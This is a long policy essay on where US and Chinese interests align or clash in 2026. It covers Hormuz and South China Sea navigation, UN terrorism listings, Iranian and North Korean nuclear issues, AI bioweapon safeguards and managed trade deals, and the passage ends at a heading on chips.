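China ratified the convention in 1996, but the United States never has. Ronald Reagan objected to its rules on mining the deep seabed. Governments revised those rules in 1994, but the full Senate has still not voted on the treaty. American officials treat its navigation rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined. This matters at Hormuz because Iran, which signed but did not ratify the convention, declared in 1982 that only parties could claim transit passage. America's failure to join also gives Beijing an easy reply when Washington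 sends warships to uphold the treaty.

### Oil, trade and pirates

China has at least as much reason as the United States to want open sea lanes. In 2024 it imported about 11 million barrels of crude oil a day, more than 70 percent of what it used. Only about a tenth of those imports came by pipeline, and close to half came from the Middle East. CSIS estimated that $3.4 trillion in trade crossed the South China Sea in 2016, including more than 64 percent of China's seaborne trade.

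The United States exports more oil than it imports, so a closed strait does not threaten it with shortages in the same way. But a closure raises prices for Americans and hurts allies such as Japan and South Korea. In September, Trump asked Xi to produce more refined fuel to steady world supply. The Korea Times noted that American voters were then facing high energy prices shortly before the midterm elections.

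The Chinese and American navies have protected shipping in the same waters before. When Somali pirates began seizing large numbers of merchant ships in 2008, China voted with the rest of the UN Security Council to let foreign navies pursue them into Somali waters. It sent warships to the Gulf of Aden that December and rotated escort groups through the area for more than fifteen years. China never joined the American-led task force, but its officers shared information with other navies and coordinated convoy schedules with some of them. In 2012 Chinese and American ships held a joint anti-piracy drill.

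This was almost entirely a matter of coordination. No government backed the pirates, Somalia's own government had consented, and the navies mainly had to avoid duplicating each other's work. The patrols also gave the Chinese navy practice at operating far from home, and in 2017 China opened its first overseas military base nearby, in Djibouti. Even American planners who welcomed the escorts had reason to be concerned about the base.

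### What the two governments said about Hormuz

Hormuz was a harder case because Iran, which was obstructing the strait, was a partner of China and at war with the United States. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February. By early March, Iran was blocking all Western-linked ships in the strait, which normally carried about a fifth of the world's oil.

China first acted at the Security Council (Lederer and Amiri, 2026, *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*). On 11 March, China and Russia abstained on a resolution, which passed 13–0, that condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours and demanded an end to all interference with shipping. On 7 April they vetoed another, proposed by Bahrain. The first draft would have authorised countries to use "all necessary means", which includes military force. After China, Russia and France objected, Bahrain limited this to defensive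 means, and then removed the authorisation. The final text only encouraged countries to coordinate defensive efforts, such as escorting merchant ships, and demanded that Iran stop attacking them. Eleven members voted for it and two abstained.

Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, blamed the United States and Israel for starting the war and had told the council that ending military operations was the most urgent task. This view is a coherent reason to oppose a resolution aimed only at Iran. But the veto is hard to explain as a refusal to authorise force, since the final draft did not authorise any. China wanted the strait open, but not through a resolution that put all the pressure on Iran, its partner, and lent support to naval escorts against it.

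Five weeks later Trump and Xi met in Beijing. The two governments' accounts of what they agreed were noticeably different in May and almost identical in September:

| | White House | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| **14 May** | Hormuz "must remain open". Xi opposed tolls and the "militarization" of the strait. | The leaders "exchanged views" on the Middle East. China's position on Hormuz was "consistent and clear". |
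| **Later in May** | Both leaders called for reopening Hormuz and agreed that no country or organisation could charge tolls. | Wang Yi, the foreign minister, repeated China's call for a swift reopening. |
| **September** | No country or institution can be allowed to impose tolls on international waterways. | The same, in nearly the same words. |

The first row comes from The Washington Times (2026). The American wording in the second row comes from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) compares it with the Chinese account, which does not include the ban on tolls. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, draws a similar contrast.

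In September Beijing included the toll clause in its own list of results, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives in full. This mattered because it publicly committed China to a principle that Iran might want to break. However, neither government's September text mentioned Hormuz. A general rule about waterways was easier for Beijing to sign than a demand that plainly referred to Iran, and it also applied to the United States, which by then had considered charging tolls itself.

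### What they did about it

In May, the White House announced that no country could charge a fee on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. In June, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum meant to end the war. Trump promised that there would be no tolls in the strait afterwards "unless they are imposed by and for the United States of America", according to Xinhua's *Trump says no Hormuz Strait tolls unless U.S. imposes them* (2026). He described any such toll as payment for America's services as the region's "Guardian Angel". The memorandum soon failed. On 13 July, Trump proposed a 20 percent fee on shipping to repay the United States for protecting the strait, but dropped it the next day in return for investment from Gulf states, as Xinhua's *Trump says will withdraw plans to charge fees in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports.

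China was also ambiguous about charges. On 23 June, Iran and Oman, which face each other across the strait, agreed to keep discussing how to manage it and what "costs" to charge for services. The next day, Trump threatened to end the peace talks if Iran was seeking payments of any kind (Xinhua, *Trump threatens to end talks if Iran charges ships*, 2026). Wang Yi took a softer line the same day. He wanted normal navigation restored soon, but said that any arrangement should respect the "sovereignty and legitimate rights and interests" of the states along the strait and conform to international practice (Xinhua, *Chinese FM calls for early normalization of shipping through Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Since the law permits fees for real services, Beijing could oppose tolls and still accept an Iranian charge that was called a service fee.

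The larger disagreement was over which ships should get through. When Trump gave up his fee, he said the strait was open to everyone "except for Iran", and kept a blockade on ships using Iranian ports or carrying Iranian cargo. China buys more Iranian oil than any other country, so opening the strait on these terms would still have cut off some of its supply. Chinese spokesmen called for "safe and free passage", as in Xinhua's *China hopes for early resumption of safe, free passage* (2026), and made no exception for Iran.

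Washington hoped that China would use its leverage as Iran's best customer. Imran Khalid's *The Xi-Trump Summit Runs on Oil that Isn't Moving* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, points out how odd this was after a decade of American efforts to depend less on China's economy. Singleton told The Washington Times in May that Xi's words had "cost China very little" and that the harder test was whether Beijing would press Tehran or buy less of its oil. Beijing may have pressed Tehran in private, but in public it continued to resist measures aimed at Iran. In July, China and Russia rejected as one-sided a text on Hormuz that the United Arab Emirates had drafted for the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, according to Press TV's *Russia, China reject UAE-drafted IMO resolution on Strait of Hormuz as 'one-sided'* (2026). Press TV, an Iranian state outlet,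 has an interest in presenting China as a friend, but the report fits China's votes in New York. Later that month, a Chinese envoy again called for safe passage, according to China Daily's *China calls for renewed Gulf talks, safe passage through Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

None of this reopened the strait. Only a dozen commodity ships crossed on the weekend before Xi arrived in Washington, down from 35 the previous weekend (Tan, *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, the leaders again backed normal oil shipments, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Two weeks later, visible crossings were at 6 percent of their pre-war level of roughly 138 ships a day (EconoTimes, *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline*, 2026). These counts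 miss tankers that switch off their transponders to avoid detection, so the true traffic was higher, but still far from normal.

The statements are good evidence that both governments preferred an open strait to a closed one, but not of how much either would give up to get it. Each put another goal above open passage. Washington would not lift its blockade of Iran to secure it, and Beijing would not openly turn on Tehran.

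### Reefs, warships and the 2016 ruling

In the South China Sea, the two governments disagree about the law. China claims almost all of the sea, and Brunei, Malaysia, the Philippines, Taiwan and Vietnam have overlapping claims. The Philippines took China to arbitration under the convention, and in 2016 the tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources across most of the sea. It also found that none of the Spratly Islands, where China has built military outposts on reefs, is entitled to an EEZ. The tribunal did not decide who owns the islands and reefs. China refused to take part and rejects the ruling. The United States takes no side on who owns the islands but considers the ruling binding on China and the Philippines.

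China joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea but rejects a ruling made under it, while the United States sends warships to defend the convention's rules without having joined. Each can fairly accuse the other of being selective, though disobeying a ruling does more direct damage to a treaty than declining to join it.

Chinese law requires foreign warships to get approval before they enter China's territorial sea. The United States holds that innocent passage needs no approval. It also holds that many of the waters China guards are not territorial, since a reef that is under water at high tide normally has no territorial sea of its own. The United States sends ships on "freedom of navigation operations" to show that it doesn't accept such restrictions.

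The other legal dispute is about EEZs. China objects to foreign military surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast, while the United States considers it as lawful there as on the high seas. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 70 miles from Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot. In 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, the *Impeccable*, south of the same island. India and Brazil also say that foreign military exercises in their EEZs need consent.

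Recent encounters have mostly involved the Philippines, which has a mutual defence treaty with the United States:

- **August 2025:** A Chinese destroyer collided with another Chinese vessel while pursuing a Philippine coast guard ship near Scarborough Shoal. Two days later the American destroyer *Higgins* sailed near the shoal. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Holds South China Sea FONOP at Scarborough Shoal* gives both accounts: the Americans said they had asserted navigational rights, and the Chinese said they had expelled the ship. The US Navy rejected China's version, according to SOFX's *US Warships Transit Near Scarborough Shoal Following Chinese Naval Collision*.
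- **June 2026:** American and Philippine forces held their seventh joint activity of the year inside the Philippine EEZ, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Philippine, U.S. forces conduct Maritime Cooperative Activity* (2026). Chinese vessels shadowed joint drills near Scarborough Shoal that month, as Zhang (2026), in *PLA vessels shadow US-Philippine drills in South China Sea near disputed shoal*, reports. On 30 June, China sent its own naval and air patrols there (CIL's *South China Sea News No. 153* (2026)).
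- **July 2026:** Manila accused Chinese coast guard personnel of hitting a member of its navy on the head with a wooden baton (gCaptain's *Chinese Coast Guard Struck Navy Sailor in South China Sea Encounter* (2026)).
- **September 2026:** The Philippine Coast Guard said that a Chinese coast guard ship had rammed a Philippine boat near Sabina Shoal, in the Spratlys. China blamed the Philippines.
- **20 October 2026:** The USS *Charleston* sailed near Sabina Shoal. The Chinese navy tracked it and said it had "illegally intruded" without Beijing's approval, according to Xinhua's *Chinese navy tracks U.S. warship near Nansha Qundao* (2026).
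- **5 December 2026:** A Chinese coast guard ship used water cannon on a Philippine one that had approached a Chinese research vessel. Beijing said the Philippine crew had deliberately disrupted a marine survey in waters under Chinese jurisdiction (China Military's *China Coast Guard takes steps after Philippine vessel disrupts marine survey operations* (2026)).

The *Charleston*'s voyage was the first known American operation of its kind in the South China Sea for more than a year, according to AsiaOne's *China sends naval forces to monitor US warship near disputed shoal* (2026). Trump may have held such patrols back while he pursued better relations with Xi, or the navy may have needed its ships in the Gulf. There may also have been unannounced voyages. Scholars interviewed for Lianhe Zaobao's *中菲互指对方撞船后 美军舰时隔一年多再驶入南中国海岛礁海域* (2026) concluded that the strategic rivalry in the western Pacific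 was fundamentally unchanged. The *Charleston* sailed less than a month after Xi's state visit to Washington and a month before Trump went to Shenzhen.

None of these incidents involved stopping a merchant ship, and China has little reason to obstruct commerce in the South China Sea because its own trade depends on the route. People who think the two countries' interests are largely aligned can fairly cite this against the claim that Beijing is about to close the sea. But the American worry is that China could gain the power to decide which warships enter. That would make it much harder for the United States to defend the Philippines and would leave merchant ships dependent on Beijing's continued goodwill.

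The legal disagreement could narrow as China's navy grows. The Soviet Union also tried to keep American warships out of its territorial waters, and in 1988 its ships deliberately bumped two of them in the Black Sea. But its global fleet benefited from free passage everywhere else, and in 1989 the two governments agreed in writing that warships have a right of innocent passage without giving notice or asking permission. Chinese naval ships have also operated in the American EEZs around Hawaii and Guam, while Beijing has so far denied Americans the same freedom near Hainan. China has little reason to accept the same rule at home while Washington tolerates its ships anyway.

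### Who could close the lanes

Even if China and the United States agreed completely on the law, the US Navy could still stop tankers carrying oil to China. Most of the oil China buys from the Gulf and Africa passes through the Strait of Malacca, between Malaysia and Indonesia, thousands of kilometres from the main Chinese naval bases. The United States has allies and bases along much of the route. Chinese strategists have called this vulnerability the "Malacca dilemma" since Hu Jintao, then president, reportedly raised it in 2003.

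The blockade of Iran gave China a new reason to worry. The United States was targeting Iran, but it also showed that it would use its navy to stop oil from reaching its buyers, the largest of which was China. Buying more American oil, as the White House said Xi was interested in doing, would make China less dependent on Hormuz and more dependent on the United States.

China has responded with overland pipelines, large oil stockpiles and a navy that can operate farther from home. The naval expansion creates a security dilemma much like the one between Britain and Germany before 1914. A fleet strong enough to protect Chinese tankers on the way from the Gulf could also threaten the tankers that supply Japan and South Korea, which use many of the same waters, so American commanders can't treat that fleet as purely defensive. If they respond with more ships, Chinese planners will have more reason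 to fear for their oil.

The American threat has limits. Tankers can avoid Malacca by taking longer routes through Indonesia, cargoes often change owners at sea, and China would still have its pipelines from Russia and Central Asia. A blockade would also disrupt the trade of America's own allies. Washington would therefore be very unlikely to attempt one except in a war, most plausibly over Taiwan. In peacetime the US Navy has helped keep open the sea lanes whose trade made China rich, and China has paid nothing for it. This is probably the best maritime evidence for Werner's view that both countries benefit from the existing order.

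Mearsheimer would reply that no great power can rely on a rival's goodwill for its fuel, and Trump's brief attempt to charge for guarding Hormuz supports his argument. American protection had been free only because successive presidents chose not to charge for it.

Several navies could share the work of protecting shipping, as they did off Somalia. That worked because no country was a partner of the pirates and the navies did not have to judge which cargoes were legitimate. At Hormuz, by contrast, the United States would have had to let Iranian oil through, or China would have had to help stop it. In the South China Sea, the two countries would first have to agree on whose waters they were guarding.

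China and the United States share an interest in getting merchant ships through in peacetime. They have not agreed on whose navy should protect those ships or when it may turn some of them back.

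## Terrorism and nuclear proliferation: common threats, different priorities

No government backed the Somali pirates, so the Chinese and American navies could work against them without offending any government. Most terrorist groups, however, threaten one of the two countries much more than the other. The two governments that cause the most worry about nuclear proliferation, Iran and North Korea, are enemies of the United States and partners of China.

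### From partnership to Xinjiang

Jiang Zemin, then China's president, sent George W. Bush his condolences within hours of the attacks of 11 September 2001. China voted for the UN Security Council resolution that required every state to freeze terrorists' money. It also shared some intelligence and let the FBI open an office in Beijing. As recently as that April, the two governments had been arguing over the mid-air collision near Hainan.

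In August 2002 the United States imposed financial sanctions on the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM), as China had wanted. ETIM was a small separatist group of Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim people of Xinjiang in China's far west. The UN listed the group the next month at the request of China, the United States and two other governments. Critics suspected that the United States had acted in exchange for China not opposing a war with Iraq. American officials denied this and said the group had planned attacks on American targets.

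The two governments disagreed about individual Uyghurs even then. The United States held 22 of them at its Guantánamo Bay prison after capturing them in Afghanistan and Pakistan. It let Chinese officials question them but refused to send them to China, where it feared they would be tortured. Instead it spent years persuading countries such as Albania and Palau to take them. The last three left for Slovakia in 2013.

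In November 2020 the Trump administration announced that it had removed ETIM from the Terrorist Exclusion List, which is used in immigration cases. The Bush administration had added the group in 2004, according to The New Arab's *US removes shadowy group blamed by China from terror list* (2020). The State Department said that for more than a decade there had been no credible evidence that ETIM still existed. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "backpedaling on international counter-terrorism cooperation", as quoted in CounterVortex's *ETIM dropped from US 'terrorist' list*.

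By then American and Chinese officials gave incompatible accounts of Xinjiang. The US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2020* said that China's response to terrorism was hard to distinguish from its suppression of peaceful activity, and that China had detained more than a million people in camps since 2017. Chinese officials credited their policies in Xinjiang with preventing any violent terrorist incident since 2016. If the American account is right, Washington had a good reason, unrelated to rivalry, to stop helping China, because it would have been helping to imprison people who threatened nobody.

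Beijing still had some grounds for its complaint. According to *US Removes Uyghur Muslim Group From Terror List*, American forces had bombed ETIM as recently as 2018, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody had seen good evidence of the group for a decade. The State Department responds that Beijing wrongly applies the name to the Turkistan Islamic Party, a violent group active in Syria and Afghanistan. That may be correct, but the American military had used the name in the same way.

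The removal also changed less than one might expect from the dispute over it. The State Department acknowledged that the United States kept ETIM under the financial sanctions imposed in 2002 because the UN listing required it to.

The disagreement has since become more practical in Syria. In 2025 Washington accepted a plan by Syria's new government to take about 3,500 foreign fighters, most of them Uyghurs, into its army, on the grounds that they would be less dangerous inside it than outside. That November, China cited concern about foreign fighters when it abstained from the Security Council vote that lifted sanctions on Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa.

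### Who gets onto the UN list

UN members have been negotiating a general convention on terrorism since the 1990s and still can't agree on a definition. Meanwhile, a Security Council committee keeps a list of people and groups associated with al-Qaeda or Islamic State. Every country must freeze the assets of those listed and ban them from travelling. All 15 committee members must consent to a new name, so China and the United States can each block any addition.

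China used this power for about a decade to protect Masood Azhar, the founder of Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan. The UN had listed the group in 2001, but China said it needed more evidence against Azhar. It dropped its objection in May 2019, after the group claimed a bombing that killed 40 Indian police officers and the United States threatened to force an open vote in the Security Council. China later delayed or blocked listings of several other militants based in Pakistan, its closest partner in South Asia.

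More recently the roles have reversed. The Balochistan Liberation Army (BLA) has killed Chinese citizens and fights for the independence of Pakistan's largest province, where China has built a port and other projects. The United States named it a foreign terrorist organisation in August 2025, while Washington's relations with Pakistan were warming, according to Bloomberg's *US Names Outlawed Pakistani Group as Terrorist Organization* (2025). The next month China and Pakistan asked the UN committee to list the group too. Firstpost reports that the United States, Britain and France put the request on hold, citing too little evidence of links to al-Qaeda or Islamic State.

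In February 2026, after deadly attacks across Balochistan, Pakistan asked the Council to act swiftly (The News, 2026). In June the same three governments blocked the request, according to The Tribune's *US blocks Pakistan, China's bid at UNSC to blacklist BLA, Majeed Brigade*. The timing probably reflects the committee's rules, which let a member hold a request for up to nine months before it must object or allow the listing.

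Washington therefore kept the BLA off the UN list, even though it calls the group terrorist itself. Its stated reason has some legal force, since the list is for associates of al-Qaeda and Islamic State and the BLA is a secular nationalist movement. China had a weaker excuse for protecting Azhar, because his group was already on the list. But Chinese officials are unlikely to give this difference much weight, since BLA attacks have killed Chinese citizens.

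Both governments can sincerely oppose terrorism and still disagree over UN listings, because each decides separately who counts as a terrorist and what to do about it. Listing the Balochistan Liberation Army would help China protect its workers and please Pakistan, but would do little for Americans. Listing Masood Azhar pleased India, which Washington was courting, and embarrassed Pakistan. The two governments have the most reason to cooperate when the same group threatens both, and Islamic State is the clearest example. The State Department records that Islamic State sympathisers stabbed two Chinese citizens in the Maldives in 2020, and that a gunman killed another Chinese citizen in Vienna in an attack the group claimed. The UN list contains hundreds of names that neither government blocked, most of them linked to Islamic State or al-Qaeda.

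Terrorism now plays little part in the two countries' diplomacy. After the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Xinhua reported that Xi had praised joint work on drugs, online fraud and the return of illegal migrants, but its report did not mention terrorism. American advocates of coexistence also now focus on other issues. The preface to Chivvis, Cuéllar and colleagues' *U.S.-China Relations for the 2030s* (2024) lists climate change, AI norms, nuclear risks and pandemics as possible areas of cooperation.

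### Iran's bomb and Iran's oil

According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that Iran "cannot have a nuclear weapon". The White House repeated the claim in September. But Chinese statements in May did not confirm it, as Davenport points out in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

There is still little reason to think Beijing wants Iran to have the bomb. China voted for UN sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it helped to redesign an Iranian reactor so it would produce less plutonium. An Iranian weapon might lead Saudi Arabia to seek one, and China buys oil from both countries.

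Beijing has not been willing to give up much to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, though. For several years China has bought about 90 percent of Iran's oil exports, or 1.4 million barrels a day in 2025 (Gornall, *Is China learning to live without Iranian oil?*, 2026). China's big state oil companies avoid Iranian crude because they depend on Western banks. The buyers are mostly private refineries, called "teapots", which get it at a large discount. Many of them do almost no business abroad, so the US Treasury has little to threaten them with (Hong Kong Economic Journal, *美國難阻中國「茶壺」煉油廠購買伊朗石油*, 2026).

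China and the United States disagree about whether the UN's sanctions on Iran are in force. Britain, France and Germany restored them in September 2025 with American support, but China and Russia maintain that this had no legal effect.

Chinese purchases of Iranian oil fell in 2026. By September, Iran was shipping China about a third as much oil as the year before, and China's teapot refineries were replacing it with Iraqi crude. The drop is poor evidence of cooperation, because the American blockade caused it. Gornall says the refineries were acting out of economic self-interest and not taking sides.

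American officials have also put other goals ahead of pressure on Iran. In August, Washington announced new sanctions on dozens of companies in mainland China and Hong Kong but spared the major Chinese banks. The Hong Kong Economic Journal took this as a sign that Washington did not want to endanger its trade truce with Beijing.

China can buy Iran's oil and still oppose an Iranian bomb. Beijing can reasonably argue that the 2015 deal was limiting Iran's programme until Trump abandoned it in 2018, and that being bombed gives a government more reason to want nuclear weapons. The purchases show that Beijing will give up little to stop Iran, but they don't show that it doesn't care. More seriously, an analyst told DW in May that China had been supplying Iran with technical information and materials for weapons. If that is true, Beijing was helping Iran to fight the United States while agreeing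 with Washington about the bomb.

Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told DW that the "obvious trade" was "Taiwan for Iran", meaning that Washington would be more cooperative on Taiwan if Beijing were more cooperative on Iran. Such a trade might suit both governments, but it would let China win concessions on Taiwan for helping to counter a danger that it also wants to avoid.

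### North Korea and the missing word

Washington's claims about North Korea became weaker over the year. In May the White House said Trump and Xi had confirmed a "shared goal to denuclearize North Korea", which China again did not confirm in its statements. In September the White House said only that they had discussed the country, according to The Korea Times. In November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on "preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons" but named no country (full text in Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). They set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

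Two weeks later Kim Jong Un made the first state visit to China by a North Korean leader in 44 years. The official accounts of his summit with Xi didn't mention denuclearisation. *China does not recognize North Korea as nuclear power* (Yi, 2026) reports that a senior official in Seoul denied this meant Beijing had accepted a nuclear North Korea. He said the two leaders' previous meetings, in September 2025 and June 2026, had also produced no mention of denuclearisation. He added that China had never called the North a nuclear weapons state, and that Xi had endorsed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in November.

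South Korea has an obvious interest in this reading, but China's silence has a more ordinary explanation. Fan Chen (2026) argues in *Has Beijing given up on a nuclear weapon-free Korean peninsula?* that Beijing is playing the issue down because pressure would probably only worsen relations with Pyongyang. However, the silence now extends beyond meetings with Kim. In November 2025, China published a white paper on arms control that left out its usual support for a nuclear-free peninsula.

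China used to put more pressure on North Korea than it does now. It voted for every round of UN sanctions between 2006 and 2017. When Trump threatened war, it enforced them so strictly that its imports from North Korea fell by almost 90 percent in 2018. But in 2022 it joined Russia in vetoing further sanctions. It now accounts for 98 percent of the North's official trade, and Xi promised Kim closer economic ties in December, according to ABC News' *What to know about North Korean leader Kim's summit* (2026). Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told ABC News that China's economic cooperation would be "the real test", because existing UN sanctions restrict much of what Kim wants, including industrial machinery.

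China would probably prefer a North Korea without nuclear weapons, since the weapons give South Korea and Japan a reason to arm and to keep American forces nearby. But it has an even stronger interest in the North Korean state's survival, because a collapse could bring refugees and perhaps American troops to China's border. The United States is more worried about missiles that can reach American cities. So the two governments could agree on the best outcome and still disagree about how much pressure to put on North Korea.

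Even that difference may be shrinking. Trump has called North Korea a nuclear power, and his administration did not mention the country in its National Security Strategy of December 2025. China also might not be able to disarm Kim if it tried. Russia has become another source of money and weapons for him, and analysts interviewed for CNA's *What Kim's state visit reveals about China's evolving priorities on North Korea* (2026) doubted that closer ties with North Korea would give Beijing more leverage.

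### Terrorists with AI

A terrorist who used AI to make a biological weapon would be a more straightforward common enemy. Iran and North Korea are useful to China in its rivalry with the United States, but neither country would gain from a terrorist releasing a contagious disease. Nobody could confine such a disease to one country, as Covid-19 showed.

The American and Chinese governments have both warned that AI could help malicious actors make biological weapons. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warns that AI could give such actors new ways to make harmful pathogens. Two months later, Chinese officials published a revised AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Each government wrote its document for its own domestic purposes, so the warnings are better evidence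 of concern than a summit statement drafted to please the other side.

Safeguards against this danger also avoid much of the dispute over who is a terrorist. A company can stop its model from explaining how to make a pathogen without knowing whether the person asking is Uyghur, Baloch or American. A laboratory that sells synthetic DNA can refuse to make a dangerous sequence for any customer who lacks a legitimate reason to have it. The dispute would return only if the two governments began exchanging names of suspicious customers, because Washington would worry that Beijing's list included peaceful Uyghur exiles.

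Each country also has more reason to adopt safeguards if the other does, since terrorists can pick whichever model is less protected. This makes the problem closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers from Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University did some of the groundwork in 2021, when they helped to produce the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code for biologists.

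Cyberattacks are less clearly a common threat. Both states break into foreign computer systems, and American officials accuse Beijing of hiring private hackers to do it. A government might therefore want to keep AI hacking tools away from criminals without restricting its own contractors.

Suspicions about biological weapons could delay even the limited exchange of testing methods that Knight and Singer propose. American officials have questioned for years whether China ever fully ended an old biological weapons programme, and Chinese officials have made similar accusations about Fort Detrick, an American military laboratory.

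Safeguards would also burden the two countries unequally. Chinese companies make the best open models, while the leading American companies mostly keep control of theirs. A ban on releasing open models that could help someone make a pathogen would protect both countries but favour the United States, much like Stein's rule for Cadillacs.

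## Trade, chips and AI customers: can markets be divided by agreement?

Safeguards are harder to agree on when they would make one country's companies lose more business than the other's. That would matter less if the two governments could also agree on how to share the business, and in 2026 they began trying to do this for ordinary goods. They set up a board to negotiate tariff cuts, and the White House announced that China would buy more American farm goods, coal and aircraft. The board does not cover advanced chips, rare earths or AI models.

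Market allocation means that governments agree on who sells what to whom. It differs from free trade, in which companies choose their own suppliers and customers, and from decoupling, in which governments cut the two economies off from each other. For example, a Chinese promise to buy 25 million tons of American soybeans fixes the seller and the amount in advance, even if Brazilian soybeans turn out to be cheaper.

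Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, has explained why Washington now favours managing trade. In December 2025 he said that China and the United States "should trade", but that the trade "needs to be managed" (Golden, *China's overcapacity problem 'doesn't mean we can't trade together'*, 2025). In April he ruled out a future with no trade at all (Semafor, *Greer*, 2026). A month later he said Washington had accepted that China would not comprehensively reform its system. Some of the practices Americans had complained about for decades, he said, were "part and parcel" of Chinese politics (Li, *US Says Decades of Trying to Convince Beijing to Rectify Trade Practices*, 2026). If China won't compete by American rules, Washington can still bargain over the amounts traded, which is a much more modest aim than the political change that Pottinger and Gallagher hope for.

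### The Board of Trade

The Board of Trade had a confused start. On 16 May, the day after the Beijing summit ended, the economist Simon Evenett asked in *The Missing Deliverable* (2026) why the two presidents had not announced it. The same day, China's commerce ministry said the governments had agreed to set up a trade board and an investment board, but it called the tariff, farm and aircraft deals "preliminary", according to McDowell News' *CHINA* (2026). The White House said in a fact sheet on 17 May that the Board of Trade would manage trade in "non-sensitive goods", a term it didn't define, and that the Board of Investment would be a forum for discussing investment.

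In September the governments named the first goods. The United States would cut tariffs on about $30 billion of imports from China, including toys, home appliances, baby products and holiday gifts. China would do the same for American farm products, medical devices, personal care products and coal. Tariffs on about 90 percent of the products would fall to the ordinary rates that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) charge one another, according to the Global Times report *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (Li, 2026).

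This fits Evenett's prediction that the board would mostly serve to undo the tariff increases of 2025, gradually and under political control. Together the two lists come to only about 9 percent of the $688 billion in goods the countries traded in 2024. Wang Yong, a professor at Peking University, told the Global Times that the governments were separating everyday goods from high technology and the security contest.

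Even the terms for everyday trade were not settled. The White House called the tariff cuts "recommendations", as The Korea Times noted, and China's commerce ministry said the board would discuss them to try to reach an agreement. The board held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to Ng. Six days later, in Shenzhen, Trump credited it with bringing "greater balance to a very lopsided relationship".

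The Shenzhen summit ended without tariff changes, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). A 2025 truce still kept the worst tariffs on hold. Under it, China has suspended a 24 percent surcharge on American goods but still charges a separate 10 percent, as EconoTimes' *APEC Trade and AI Agenda Coincides with Separate Trump-Xi-Putin Talks* (2026) reports. In September the two sides extended the truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027, and they were expected to discuss a longer extension in Miami. Weisel's *Post U.S.-China Summit* (2026) had called the relationship "managed instability" in May.

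### What China has bought

The table compares the main promises with what had happened by late November 2026:

| Promise | Progress |
|---|---|
| China buys 25 million tons of US soybeans in 2026 | Nearly met |
| China buys at least $17 billion a year of other US farm goods, with a smaller amount for 2026 | $7.2 billion from January to September |
| China reopens its market to US beef | Permits renewed, but shipments barely recovered |
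| China eases shortages of rare earths | Shipments far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025 |
| China buys 200 Boeing aircraft | Purchase approved in May |
| China imports at least 10 million tons of US coal a year | Not due until 2027 and 2028 |
| Both cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods | Still pending |

China made the soybean pledge in the Busan deal of 2025, promising, according to the White House, to buy 25 million tons in each of the next three years. *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful* (Good, 2026) reports that China was close to the first year's target by mid-November. But in the American fiscal year that ended in September, soybean exports to China had fallen by a third, to 14.5 million tons (Good, 2026, *U.S. Warns China Over Farm Trade Pledges Despite Soybean Buying*). So far the pledge has mainly helped restore trade that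 the tariff war had interrupted.

China's purchases of other farm goods were heading for their lowest level in seven years. The $7.2 billion figure comes from a Reuters analysis of Chinese customs data, reported in Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network's *Chinese buying of U.S. farm goods remains weak* (2026). The White House never said when purchases began to count toward the 2026 target. If they began to count in mid-May, China would have to buy about $10.6 billion by the end of December, but at the pace of the first nine months it would buy only about $6 billion in that time.

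Beijing never formally confirmed the $17 billion. In July a commerce ministry spokesman said that the two sides had set "guiding" targets and that companies would decide what to buy based on their needs and market conditions, according to 环球网's *外媒：中国买家购入8至10船美国大豆，12月起开始装运* (2026). This is partly true, since American beef has become expensive and Chinese demand for it is weak. But in November China said that further farm purchases depended on the promised tariff cuts, which suggests that the government has more say over purchases than the spokesman implied.

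Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that the Chinese had learned not to "fulfil their side of a promise all at once". Washington also has reason to be wary. In January 2020, Trump's first administration got China to promise an extra $200 billion of purchases over two years, but the economist Chad Bown later found that China had bought none of the extra.

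China has reason to buy slowly if it expects new American restrictions, and the United States has reason to withhold tariff cuts if it expects China to break its promises. Together these policies can stall a deal that both governments want. So even trade in wheat and toys involves both shared and opposing interests, and either government can still use goods labelled "non-sensitive" as leverage.

### Chips and rented computers

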